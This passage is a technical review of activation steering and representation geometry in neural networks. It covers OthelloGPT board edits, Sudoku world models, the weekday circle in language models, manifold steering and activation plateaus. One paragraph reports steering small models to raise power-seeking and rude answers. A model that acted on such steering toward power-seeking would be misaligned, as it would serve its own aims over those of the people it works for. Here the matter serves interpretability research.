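Each unreachable board is only one tile away from a real position, though no game produces it and Li and colleagues describe these boards as far from anything in the training distribution. Even in the reachable cases, no input combines the original moves with the target board, because a list of moves determines the board completely. A different game could reach that board. Both sets therefore test new combinations of moves and board, and the unreachable set adds boards that are themselves impossible.

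### Replacing the search with one vector

Li and colleagues had concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly, because linear probes for black, white and empty had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes reached 99% accuracy in the middle layers if they classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75%.

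A disc can be described by whether it belongs to the player about to move or by its colour, and a multiplication converts the first description into the second. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. Then m × t is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A network can have one direction for m and another for t without having a single direction for m × t.

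*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later supported the relative version by comparing probes with baselines that use simpler information. A linear probe for mine, theirs and empty reached 98.6% accuracy, well above every baseline. A linear probe for black, white and empty reached 74.5%, and knowing only where players had placed discs was enough to explain that score.

With linear directions, the edit no longer needs a search. To change a tile, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the tile's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the last move's activation at each layer. This is linear steering rather than value setting. They tested 1,000 cases and did not report results for unreachable boards separately.

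| Edit | Target boards | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, gradient steps | reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, gradient steps | unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, added vector, colour changed | one mixed benchmark | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, added vector, disc erased | one mixed benchmark | 2.73 | 0.02 |

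Erasing a disc is a strong test because it produces a combination of disc count and move count that cannot occur in any game. Every move adds one disc and none removes any, so a game always has 24 discs after 20 moves, but erasing one leaves 23. The predictions still matched the edited board almost perfectly.

These results show that the network uses its code for the board, but it may also use other information. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network may have simpler ways to work out the legal moves when few tiles are empty. Edits made after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

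### Why an impossible board can still work

One likely reason is that the network codes the tiles more or less separately, so changing one tile gives a new board made of familiar tile values. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an activation holds a second copy of each tile's state. For each tile, they removed the two directions that their linear probe used, then trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three options. This means that layer has no second linear copy of the tile's state that could contradict an edit along those directions.

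The game's rules also help, because whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of discs running out from its tile. An impossible arrangement in one corner doesn't affect a line elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found signs that the network also treats parts of the board separately. They fitted small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about particular tiles, to the activity of individual neurons. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Some of these neurons respond when one particular diagonal makes a move legal.

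They then switched off the neurons associated with one such pattern. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the legal move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore matter for the patterns they appear to detect, although in most cases the network could still predict the move without them.

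On this account, an unreachable board is new as a whole, but most of its lines are familiar. This fits the low error rates but remains a hypothesis. A direct test would compare edits that create unfamiliar lines with edits that leave every relevant line familiar.

Combining several edits puts more strain on separate coding. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, modelled the code for the board as a sum of products. Each square s has a vector r_s, each of the three states has a vector f, and the board is the matrix

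B = Σ r_s f_{y(s)}ᵀ,

where y(s) is the state of square s and the sum runs over all 64 squares. Changing square s from one state to another adds r_s(f_new − f_old)ᵀ to B. If r_s is perpendicular to the vector for another square, the change has no effect on what a probe reads there.

Lee and colleagues translated such changes back into activations and tested them on 1,000 held-out games. Errors were close to zero, even when they edited several tiles at once. This test was less demanding than the one on unreachable boards for two reasons. They kept only target boards that they judged legal, excluding those with disconnected groups of discs. They also tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 in every combination across the edited tiles in each test case. The near-zero errors therefore show that suitable strengths usually exist, but not that a single strength fixed in advance would work as well.

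The squares are not completely separate either. The probe that Lee and colleagues studied most closely gives each of the 64 squares a vector of 52 numbers, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The vectors of adjacent squares tend to overlap most. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to squares next to it on the board, a much larger share than in comparison probes trained on random boards or random codes. Editing one tile is therefore most likely to disturb the readings for the tiles around it. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores the board as such a product.

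*Emergent World Representations* gives another hint about these side effects. Li and colleagues added a penalty for changing the probe's reading of the other 63 tiles. The average error was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, depending on its strength, so the penalty did not clearly help. However, they measured error from the predicted moves, so the score would miss a disturbed tile that affects no legal move.

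### Whether the edited activations were natural

These Othello experiments measured the probes' outputs and the network's predicted moves, but none tested whether the edited activations lay near natural ones. Gradient steps move an activation in the direction that reduces the probe's mismatch fastest, and activations from real boards may not vary in that direction. Adding a vector of adjustable length can also push a tile's coordinate beyond the values it takes in any game. The network's later layers produced correct moves from the edited activations, but they could have done so even if those activations were unusual. Grant and colleagues found that several other common kinds of intervention do shift activations away from the natural distribution (a later section describes how they measured this).

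If a board is reachable, a researcher could run other games that arrive at the same position and compare their activations with the edited activations. An unreachable board has no such games, so the researcher could at best use reachable boards that share most of its tiles, and would have to decide which similarities matter.

### When one value cannot change alone

A separate code for each tile suits Othello, but networks trained on other tasks can divide the information differently. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on worked Sudoku solutions. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9-by-9 grid so that each digit appears exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box. The network completely solved 97.5% of new grids.

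Probes for the digit in a given cell were only about 80% accurate, while probes for whether a given row, column or box already contained a digit were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. The network seems to keep track of the groups that the rules refer to, so an edit meant to change one cell and leave the others alone does not match how it represents the grid.

Changing a single value in this code has the same problem. On any valid grid, full or partial, the numbers of rows, columns and boxes containing a 5 are equal, because each 5 has its own row, column and box. Marking 5 as present in one more row without changing the columns and boxes therefore describes a grid that cannot exist.

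Kniazev and Fijalkow changed all three values together. They took the activation just before the network placed a digit and replaced its row, column and box coordinates with those from the activation just after. The network should then treat the digit as already placed. Its top prediction changed in 99% of cases. With edits at layers 3 and 4, the new prediction was still a valid move on the original grid about three-quarters of the time, which suggests the edit left much of the rest of the state intact.

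The same code explains why editing one cell also affects others. A digit is a candidate for a cell only if it is absent from that cell's row, column and box, so the direction for "5 is a candidate here" is roughly a sum of three parts. Two cells in the same row but different boxes share one part, and two cells in the same row and box share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured average cosine similarities of 0.33 and 0.65 between the directions for these two kinds of pairs, close to one-third and two-thirds. These similarities are dot products of unit directions, like the earlier w·v, so editing one cell also shifts the other.

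*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) analyzes this kind of spillover by assuming that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. It bounds how far the network's output after an edit can differ from the output the edit should produce. In its numerical example, making the directions less aligned reduces that difference.

Even when concepts have separate directions, editing one can change others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then looked for these concepts in two language models. They used probes and sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from activations without labels. Most of the learned directions were sensitive to only one concept, but steering along them often changed other concepts too.

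Mueller and colleagues also controlled how often particular values appeared together, for example by adding more sentences that were both positive and about science. Probes identified the concepts equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then became worse. The researchers note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. In theory, a few examples in which the concepts differ can be enough to separate them.

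In the book review data, sentiment a and topic b are always equal. If the network adds au + bv to an activation, for some vectors u and v, the sum is therefore always a(u + v). We can learn u + v from the natural activations, but not u and v separately. For example, if u + v = (1, 1), then u could be (1, 0) and v (0, 1), or u could be (1, 0.5) and v (0, 0.5).

Editing the activation (0, 0) to make the review positive without changing its topic gives (1, 0) under the first division and (1, 0.5) under the second. If a later layer outputs yes whenever the second number exceeds 0.25, the first edit produces no and the second produces yes, although both divisions fit every natural activation. One positive review of a novel would show which division is correct, provided that the network adds the two concepts in this way.

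Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the same problem in *Position* to argue that the available variation limits what researchers can learn about a network's concepts. If every observed change affects sentiment and topic together, a method can recover their combination but cannot identify which part is sentiment. They add that a claim about what would have happened on a particular input must specify what stays fixed. For these reviews, "change the sentiment and hold the topic" does not yet specify a single edit, so the experiment has no single answer.

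Collecting more varied inputs can fix this if the two concepts go together only by accident, as they do in the reviews, but not if the connection is part of what the concepts mean. A 5 in a row of a Sudoku grid is always also in a column, so a researcher who wants to change one has to say what should happen to the other.

The box result gives a geometric argument for the same conclusion. If natural activations occur only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), every swap produces a natural activation only when one of the two perpendicular axes runs through both points. A swap along that axis changes sentiment and topic together, and the coordinate on the other axis is the same for every input.

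## Moving between values along a curve

Suppose a researcher wants to move an activation gradually from Monday to Thursday. A good path would pass close to the natural activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. The value-setting formula moves the activation in a straight line, which passes near them only if the network stores the four days roughly in a row. If the days form a circle, the line cuts across the inside, and the edited activation can end up in a region where no input puts an activation, even though Tuesday and Wednesday both occur in ordinary inputs.

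### How language models use the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found the circle among the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with several similar directions, so the researchers grouped similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group could rebuild. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group traced the weekday circle and another a circle of months. Each group's rebuilt activations usually varied most along a direction that tracked how strongly the group responded. The loop's radius also depended on the strength of that response, so the full shape is more like a cone than a flat ring.

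To test whether models use the circle, researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Counting Monday as 0, the answer is the starting day plus the number of days, starting again from 0 after 6. On a circle, adding days means turning through an angle. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar problems about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama 3 8B got 143. Both models failed when the same kind of sum used plain numbers. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 weekday problems right, about what guessing would give, so a model can evidently arrange the days in a circle without being able to calculate with it.

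In Mistral and Llama, moving the starting day to another point on the circle changed the answer. In early layers, this edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. It stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last position in the text. In the sweep across the plane at layer 5 of Mistral, the highest-scoring answer changed with the angle, which suggests that the model reads the day from the angle.

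The choice of plane also mattered. Engels and colleagues scored each edit by how far the original answer stayed ahead of the new one, so a more negative score means a stronger edit. At layer 8, a plane fitted to the weekday problems scored −2.58 and the autoencoder's plane scored −2.01. With the same two planes at layer 6, the fitted plane scored 0.03 and the autoencoder's scored −2.32. The fitted plane probably captured details specific to layer 8.

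### Where a straight line goes

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line between two days k steps apart is then cos(πk/7) from the centre.

| Days apart | Distance of midpoint from centre | Length of straight line | Length along circle | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
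| 3 | 0.22 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 1.38 |

The line and the circle almost coincide between neighbouring days, but between Monday and Thursday the line passes close to the empty centre. The line's midpoint is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the farthest, Saturday, so it doesn't closely resemble any day. The halfway point along the circle is 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday.

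The straight line passes through the same angles as the arc, in the same order, but it passes through the middle ones more quickly. Tuesday is the nearest day for about 14% of the line, compared with a third of the arc. If later layers used only the angle, the output would still go from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, but problems arise if those layers also depend on the radius.

In a simple example, each day's score is 10 times the dot product of the activation with that day's point, and all non-day words together have a fixed score of 5. A softmax, the usual last step in a language model, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total to get probabilities. At Tuesday's own point, Tuesday gets 95%. Along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, every dot product changes at a constant rate, so Tuesday's score falls steadily from 6.2 and its probability never rises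 above about 15%. At the midpoint of the line, the non-day words get 89%. Halfway along the arc, by contrast, Tuesday and Wednesday get almost 50% each.

An edit along a curve can also fail when a probe reads the concept perfectly. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, illustrates this with a helix, on which the value t has the activation (t, cos t, sin t). A probe that reads the first number recovers t exactly. But if we start from (0, 1, 0) and set the first number to π, we get (π, 1, 0), while the natural activation for π is (π, −1, 0). The probe reads π, but the edited activation is at a distance of 2 from the natural one. A fixed steering direction follows such a curve only over stretches where equal changes in the value produce nearly equal changes in the activation.

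Small changes are therefore safer. For several visual attributes in text-to-image models, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) measured how much of the attribute's path a straight line would miss. The missed share grew with the range, reaching 25% for the full range of hair curliness and 14% for facial expression.

### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, developed a method that follows the curve. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Their method, manifold steering, works as follows:

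1. Run the network on all the questions and record the activation at the last token in layer 28. Reduce each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.
2. Average the activations for questions with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday. These averages are the centroids.
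3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through the centroids in order. For weekdays and months, join its ends.
4. Give each point on the curve a coordinate u. For letters and ages, u is the position in the sequence. For weekdays and months, it is the angle around the loop.
5. Choose 50 evenly spaced values of u from the start to the target, and find the corresponding points on the curve.
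6. Write each point's 64 numbers into the activation, leave the rest of it unchanged, and let the network finish.

This fitted curve is the activation manifold. For comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 points on the straight line between the start and target centroids, a method they call linear steering. They tested both methods on 16 prompts and up to 50 pairs of values per task.

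They also needed a standard for natural outputs. For each question, they recorded the probability of every possible answer and put the remaining probability in an "other" category. They averaged these distributions by correct answer, as they had the activations. To measure how far apart two distributions p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

where √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities. The squares of those roots add up to 1, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible answer. A spline through the averaged distributions, fitted so that it stays on the sphere, is the behaviour manifold. For weekdays it is also a loop, because the model gives most of the probability that is not on the right day to the neighbouring days.

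Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Using straight-line distances between activations lowered the correlations to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

Steering along the activation manifold moved probability through the answers in order. Steering along the straight line made it jump between answers that were not adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some lines, the total probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single answer, as in the simple output rule above.

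To score a path, they compared the output p at each of its 50 points with the nearest distribution q on the behaviour manifold by computing −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). The sum measures overlap and equals 1 when p and q are identical. Adding the results over the 50 points gives the path's output energy, which is lower for more natural outputs. Dividing the energy by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap.

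| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, straight line | Typical overlap, curve | Typical overlap, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Following the curve instead of the straight line cut the energy by a factor of about 2.8 on average. The absolute difference is small for weekdays and months, where even the straight line produced outputs close to natural ones most of the time, but much larger for ages. Energy is measured against the behaviour manifold, which is only an interpolation between averaged outputs. A low energy between Tuesday and Wednesday therefore shows that the output is close to the spline, but not that any real question produces it.

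### How much of the gain comes from the path

Manifold steering changed only 64 components of the activation and kept the prompt's values for the rest, while linear steering replaced the whole activation. This difference, rather than the difference in paths, could explain part of the gap in energy.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on the same four tasks with an instruction-tuned version of the model, and let each method replace only the 64 components. The energies were then almost equal (on weekdays, 0.1014 for the straight line and 0.1011 for the curve). However, neither method controlled the model well. A weekday was the most probable next token at only 4% to 5% of the points on either path, and the target day was the most probable at the end of only 29% of the paths. Two edits that rarely take effect will score about the same whatever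 path they follow, so this test can't show how much of the original gap came from the curve. It does show that the choice of components to replace matters a great deal.

A video experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem because both paths ran through all 64 numbers of the activation. They trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car can be at any position, so every intermediate value has a natural activation and a correct picture. They steered the car's position from −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination.

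These pictures are better evidence than the accompanying numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation and behaviour curves in this network, and 0.06 for straight lines. But they calculated the "behaviour" from the activation's distances to points on the activation curve, so some agreement was built in.

The method also works with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave Llama 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model learned from the text which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted position in one direction and had little effect on the other. Causal abstraction requires this kind of independent control, which here comes from coordinates that bend with the sheet.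 Moving along a straight line again made the prediction jump between the endpoints.

### Working backwards from outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also reversed the experiment, looking for activations that would produce a chosen series of outputs. They picked 20 target distributions along the behaviour manifold. An optimizer started with a straight line between two activation centroids and adjusted it by moving ten control points in the first 32 PCA directions until the network's outputs matched the targets. The procedure used nothing from the fitted activation curve except the two centroids at its ends.

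The optimized path, called the pullback, bent towards that curve. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the match with R², which is 1 if every point lies on the manifold-steering path and falls as points get farther from it.

| Task | R², pullback | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The optimized path matched the curve clearly better than the straight line did in every task, though the match was only moderate for ages. The score counts only the directions in which the curve extends, so a path could stray from the curve in other directions without affecting its score. For months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues also penalized activations of unusual length, to keep the optimizer from taking what they describe as a shortcut. Optimizing for natural outputs can therefore help a search find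 natural activations, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

These experiments led Wurgaft and colleagues to describe steering as a choice of metric, a rule that sets the length of a small step at each point in activation space. If the matrix G(h) defines the metric at activation h, a small step s has length √(sᵀG(h)s). The shortest path between two points under the metric is called a geodesic.

| Metric | G(h) | Which steps are cheap |
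|---|---|---|
| Flat | I | all steps of the same length cost the same |
| Density | I / (αe^(−E(h)) + β) | steps through regions with many natural activations |
| Pullback | JᵀgJ + εI | steps that hardly change the output |

Here I is the identity matrix. In the density metric, e^(−E(h)) is high where natural activations are common, and α and β set how strongly the length of a step varies. In the pullback metric, J describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation, g measures distance between outputs, and ε adds a small length to steps that don't change the output.

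On the weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the straight line. The arc is therefore shorter under the density metric if the metric weights distance through the interior more than 1.38 times as heavily as distance along the arc. Between neighbouring days, a weight just over 3% higher is enough.

The density and pullback metrics can assign different lengths to the same path. If the output stays constant throughout an empty region, a path across it has almost no length under the pullback metric but is long under the density metric. A researcher who wants to keep activations natural needs the density metric, while one who cares only about outputs can use the pullback metric. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the two metrics led to similar paths in their tasks.

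They had chosen tasks where some agreement was likely. The concept they edited was the answer itself, and layer 28 is close to the end of the network, where activations must be nearly ready to produce an output. They list intermediate steps of a calculation and more abstract concepts, such as sycophancy, as future work. Early layers may behave differently, since *Spokes, not a Ring* found a more step-like response to movement around the weekday loop at layer 2 than at layer 28 (discussed in the next section).

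### Steering a model's estimate of an average

With weekdays, only some of the points between Monday and Thursday have a known meaning. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a concept for which every intermediate value can occur. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a histogram of its predictions for the next number. After about 100 numbers, that histogram closely matched the distribution the list came from.

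Sarfati and colleagues collected last-layer activations for lists with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, and found that the activations formed a curve. They then tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500 in two ways. Linear steering added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The other method followed a spline through the average activations for the intermediate means.

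Both methods could bring the mean to 500, but the straight path made the model's distribution much wider than it should have been, while the spline kept the standard deviation close to 100. Ordinary inputs produce the value that the straight path missed, so a researcher can check the correct result by giving the model numbers with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

Nothing about the concept forces the path to bend. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the logarithm of the probability of a number x is

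μx/10,000 − x²/20,000

plus a constant that makes no difference after the softmax. This expression changes in proportion to μ. Apart from a rescaling step, a language model computes its output scores as a linear function of the last layer's activations, so in principle a straight line of activations could produce the right distribution for every mean. The curve is a fact about how this model stores the information, and researchers could discover it only by measuring activations.

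An edit can also miss its target and still produce a natural activation. A list with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 200 is an ordinary input, and the model represents it with activations on another curve. Wide estimates also arise when the data change. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path may therefore have reached an activation that resembles a natural state of greater uncertainty. Comparing the outputs can't distinguish this from an activation unlike any natural one.

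Setting the mean and the standard deviation together requires a surface fitted to inputs in which both vary, much as the earlier book reviews needed examples in which sentiment and topic differed. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for each value, both passing through μ = 500 and σ = 100, and added the movements along the two curves to predict the activation for other pairs of values. The predictions did not match the real averages.

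They also tried steering with probes, one for each of nine means. Moving along the difference between the probe directions for 300 and 700 widened the distribution, as the first straight path had. Following a smooth curve through the probe directions kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. The directions that best distinguish values may differ from those in which activations move as the value changes.

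### Other curved paths and what they assume

Manifold steering needs a label for every activation and a known order for the values. Several other methods work without one or both of these requirements, but each makes its own assumption about the shape of activation space.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) classifies steering methods by whether they treat activations as points in flat space or on a sphere. Spherical methods turn an activation towards the target and keep its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes a version that makes the smallest turn needed to reach a chosen concept score. This approach makes sense if the concept depends on an activation's direction and its length is worth preserving.

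Preserving an activation's length does not necessarily keep it on a smaller curve within the space. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, and the rest of the activation is perpendicular to the circle's plane and has length 10. An activation on the circle then has a total length of 10.05. At the midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday, the total length is 10.00. Stretching that activation to 10.05 moves it from 0.222 to 0.224 from the circle's centre, so it remains almost as far from every day as before.

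*PersonaManifold* (2026) links each activation for a persona, a character that a model can adopt, to its nearest neighbours. It then finds the shortest route through these links and smooths it into a curve. This method needs no formula for the curve's shape, but it needs enough examples between the two ends. The curve's advantage over a straight line depends on the ratio of their lengths, the same ratio as in the weekday table, and disappears as that ratio approaches 1.

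Oozeer and colleagues learn the metric by training an encoder, a small neural network that maps activations into a new space. They train it so that the distance between two activations in that space matches the Hellinger distance between the outputs they lead to. A path that is short in the new space should therefore change the output as little as possible. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but it doesn't need labels for individual prompts or an order for the answers. For the weekdays, they also calculated the exact pullback metric, which is about a thousand times slower to evaluate. The paths from the two metrics differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints.

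| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned metric | Intermediate answers visited, spline | Intermediate answers visited, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 37% | 63% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 82% | 50% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 59% | 28% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 95% | 14% |

The learned metric gave the most natural outputs for weekdays and months, and the least natural for letters and ages. It reached the target more reliably than the other methods, but it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the other methods replaced 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues also tested versions of the encoder in the 64-dimensional space, but these barely changed the model's output, so the larger edit probably accounts for much of the added control.

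Oozeer and colleagues don't explain why the method does worse with more answers. One possible reason is that the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1. If the model is confident about each age, the outputs for 20 and 30 are about as far apart as those for 20 and 80. The distances then contain almost no information about the order of widely separated ages, so little would make the encoder route a path from 20 to 80 through 50. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance along the behaviour manifold, but they have to supply the order themselves.

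*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for behaviours with only two labelled groups of examples, such as answers that seek power and answers that don't. The method uses polynomial kernel PCA, which in effect adds products of the activation's numbers as extra coordinates and then finds the main directions of variation. A straight step in these coordinates can correspond to a curved one in the original space. The method maps an activation into the new coordinates, moves it from one group's average towards the other's, and maps it approximately back. It then restores the part of the activation that the mapping lost. Its main assumption is that a polynomial of degree 2 or 3 can describe the curve.

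Raval and colleagues tested their method on eight behaviours and traits in two models, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters. It had a larger effect than linear steering in ten of the sixteen cases, a smaller effect in five, and the same effect in one. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. But it raised the same model's rudeness score by only 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for linear steering.

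These results measure how well the edits control the model, but they can't show whether the path follows activations that real inputs would produce. When the concept is the average of a list of numbers, a researcher can give the model a list that averages 500 and compare the resulting activation with the edited one. Researchers can't check the middle of the path to power-seeking this way, because they have no agreed set of texts that are exactly halfway there.

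## Testing whether the points between known values mean anything

A curve through the activations for the seven days of the week also passes through infinitely many other points, whose positions depend on the fitting method. A cubic spline and a perfect circle put the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday in slightly different places, and neither uses any data from between the two days. The network may represent something at that midpoint, such as Monday night, or the midpoint may mean nothing.

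In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) define the continuous manifold assumption as the belief that every point on a fitted curve corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept. They check whether inputs produce activations in the gaps between known values, and whether an activation there affects the rest of the network as an intermediate value would. After four tests on the weekday ring, they conclude that it is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle.

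A circular arrangement is weak evidence of continuity, because it can arise from the seven weekday names alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to a symmetry in text, where how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. Suppose that the similarity of two weekdays also depends only on how far apart they are. A 7-by-7 table then holds all the similarities, with no entries for points between days. If neighbouring days are the most alike, the main directions of variation in this table still put the days in order around a circle.

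Engels and colleagues also noticed the gaps. In their first plots, the days of the week sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. *Manifold steering*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind that method, also describes seven clusters in a rough circle.

### Where small changes have little effect

The first of the four tests measures perturbation sensitivity, which is how much a small change to an activation alters what the network computes later. Adding a small step s to an activation at an early layer changes a later activation by about Js, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. The Frobenius norm of J, written ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a step of length δ in a random direction in n dimensions, the average squared change in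 the later activation is about δ²‖J‖²/n, so ‖J‖ summarises sensitivity across all directions.

Small changes to the activations that real inputs produce tend to have little effect on a network's output. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. There was no such plateau around activations drawn at random from a normal distribution. Heimersheim suspected that the network was correcting small errors, but warned that the result might just mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations. Even in that case, the difference would be enough to help recognise unusual activations.

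*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built less random artificial activations out of sparse autoencoder features, but still found no plateaus around them like those around real activations.

Where two plateaus meet, the output changes quickly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the last token's activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's, just after the first layer, and measured the change in the output at 50 points. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very", the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between a sentence about a cloud of "mist" and one about a cloud of "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate, which the researchers took to mean that both activations lay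 in the same region. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, the jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Models with random weights showed almost no jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large become flatter, and their boundaries steeper, as the number of layers between the edit and the measurement grows. Holding the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same for attention made little difference. The norm of the perceptrons' Jacobians peaked at the boundaries.

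In a one-number example, Monday is −1, Tuesday is 1, and every layer turns x into (3x − x³)/2. This leaves both days where they are and moves values between them towards the nearer day. An edit that goes 60% of the way from Monday to Tuesday sets the value to 0.2, which becomes 0.30 after one layer and 0.995, practically Tuesday, after six. At the midpoint, each layer multiplies a small change by 1.5, so six layers multiply it by about 11, while at either day a small change almost disappears. Moving the edit steadily from one day to the other therefore produces a gentle curve when measured after one layer and something close to a step after six.

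### Sensitivity around the weekday ring

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues had. For a prompt with activation a that mentions day s, they wrote

x = a + σ(u) − c_s,

where c_s is the centroid for day s and σ(u) is the chosen point on the curve. The edit moves the activation around the ring but keeps whatever sets this prompt apart from others about the same day.

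The researchers took 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train," and used each with all seven days. They edited the weekday's activation at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect at the full stop. As the edit moved around the ring at constant speed, the output and the layer-28 activation changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This difference in speed grew from layer to layer, as expected from the work on plateaus.

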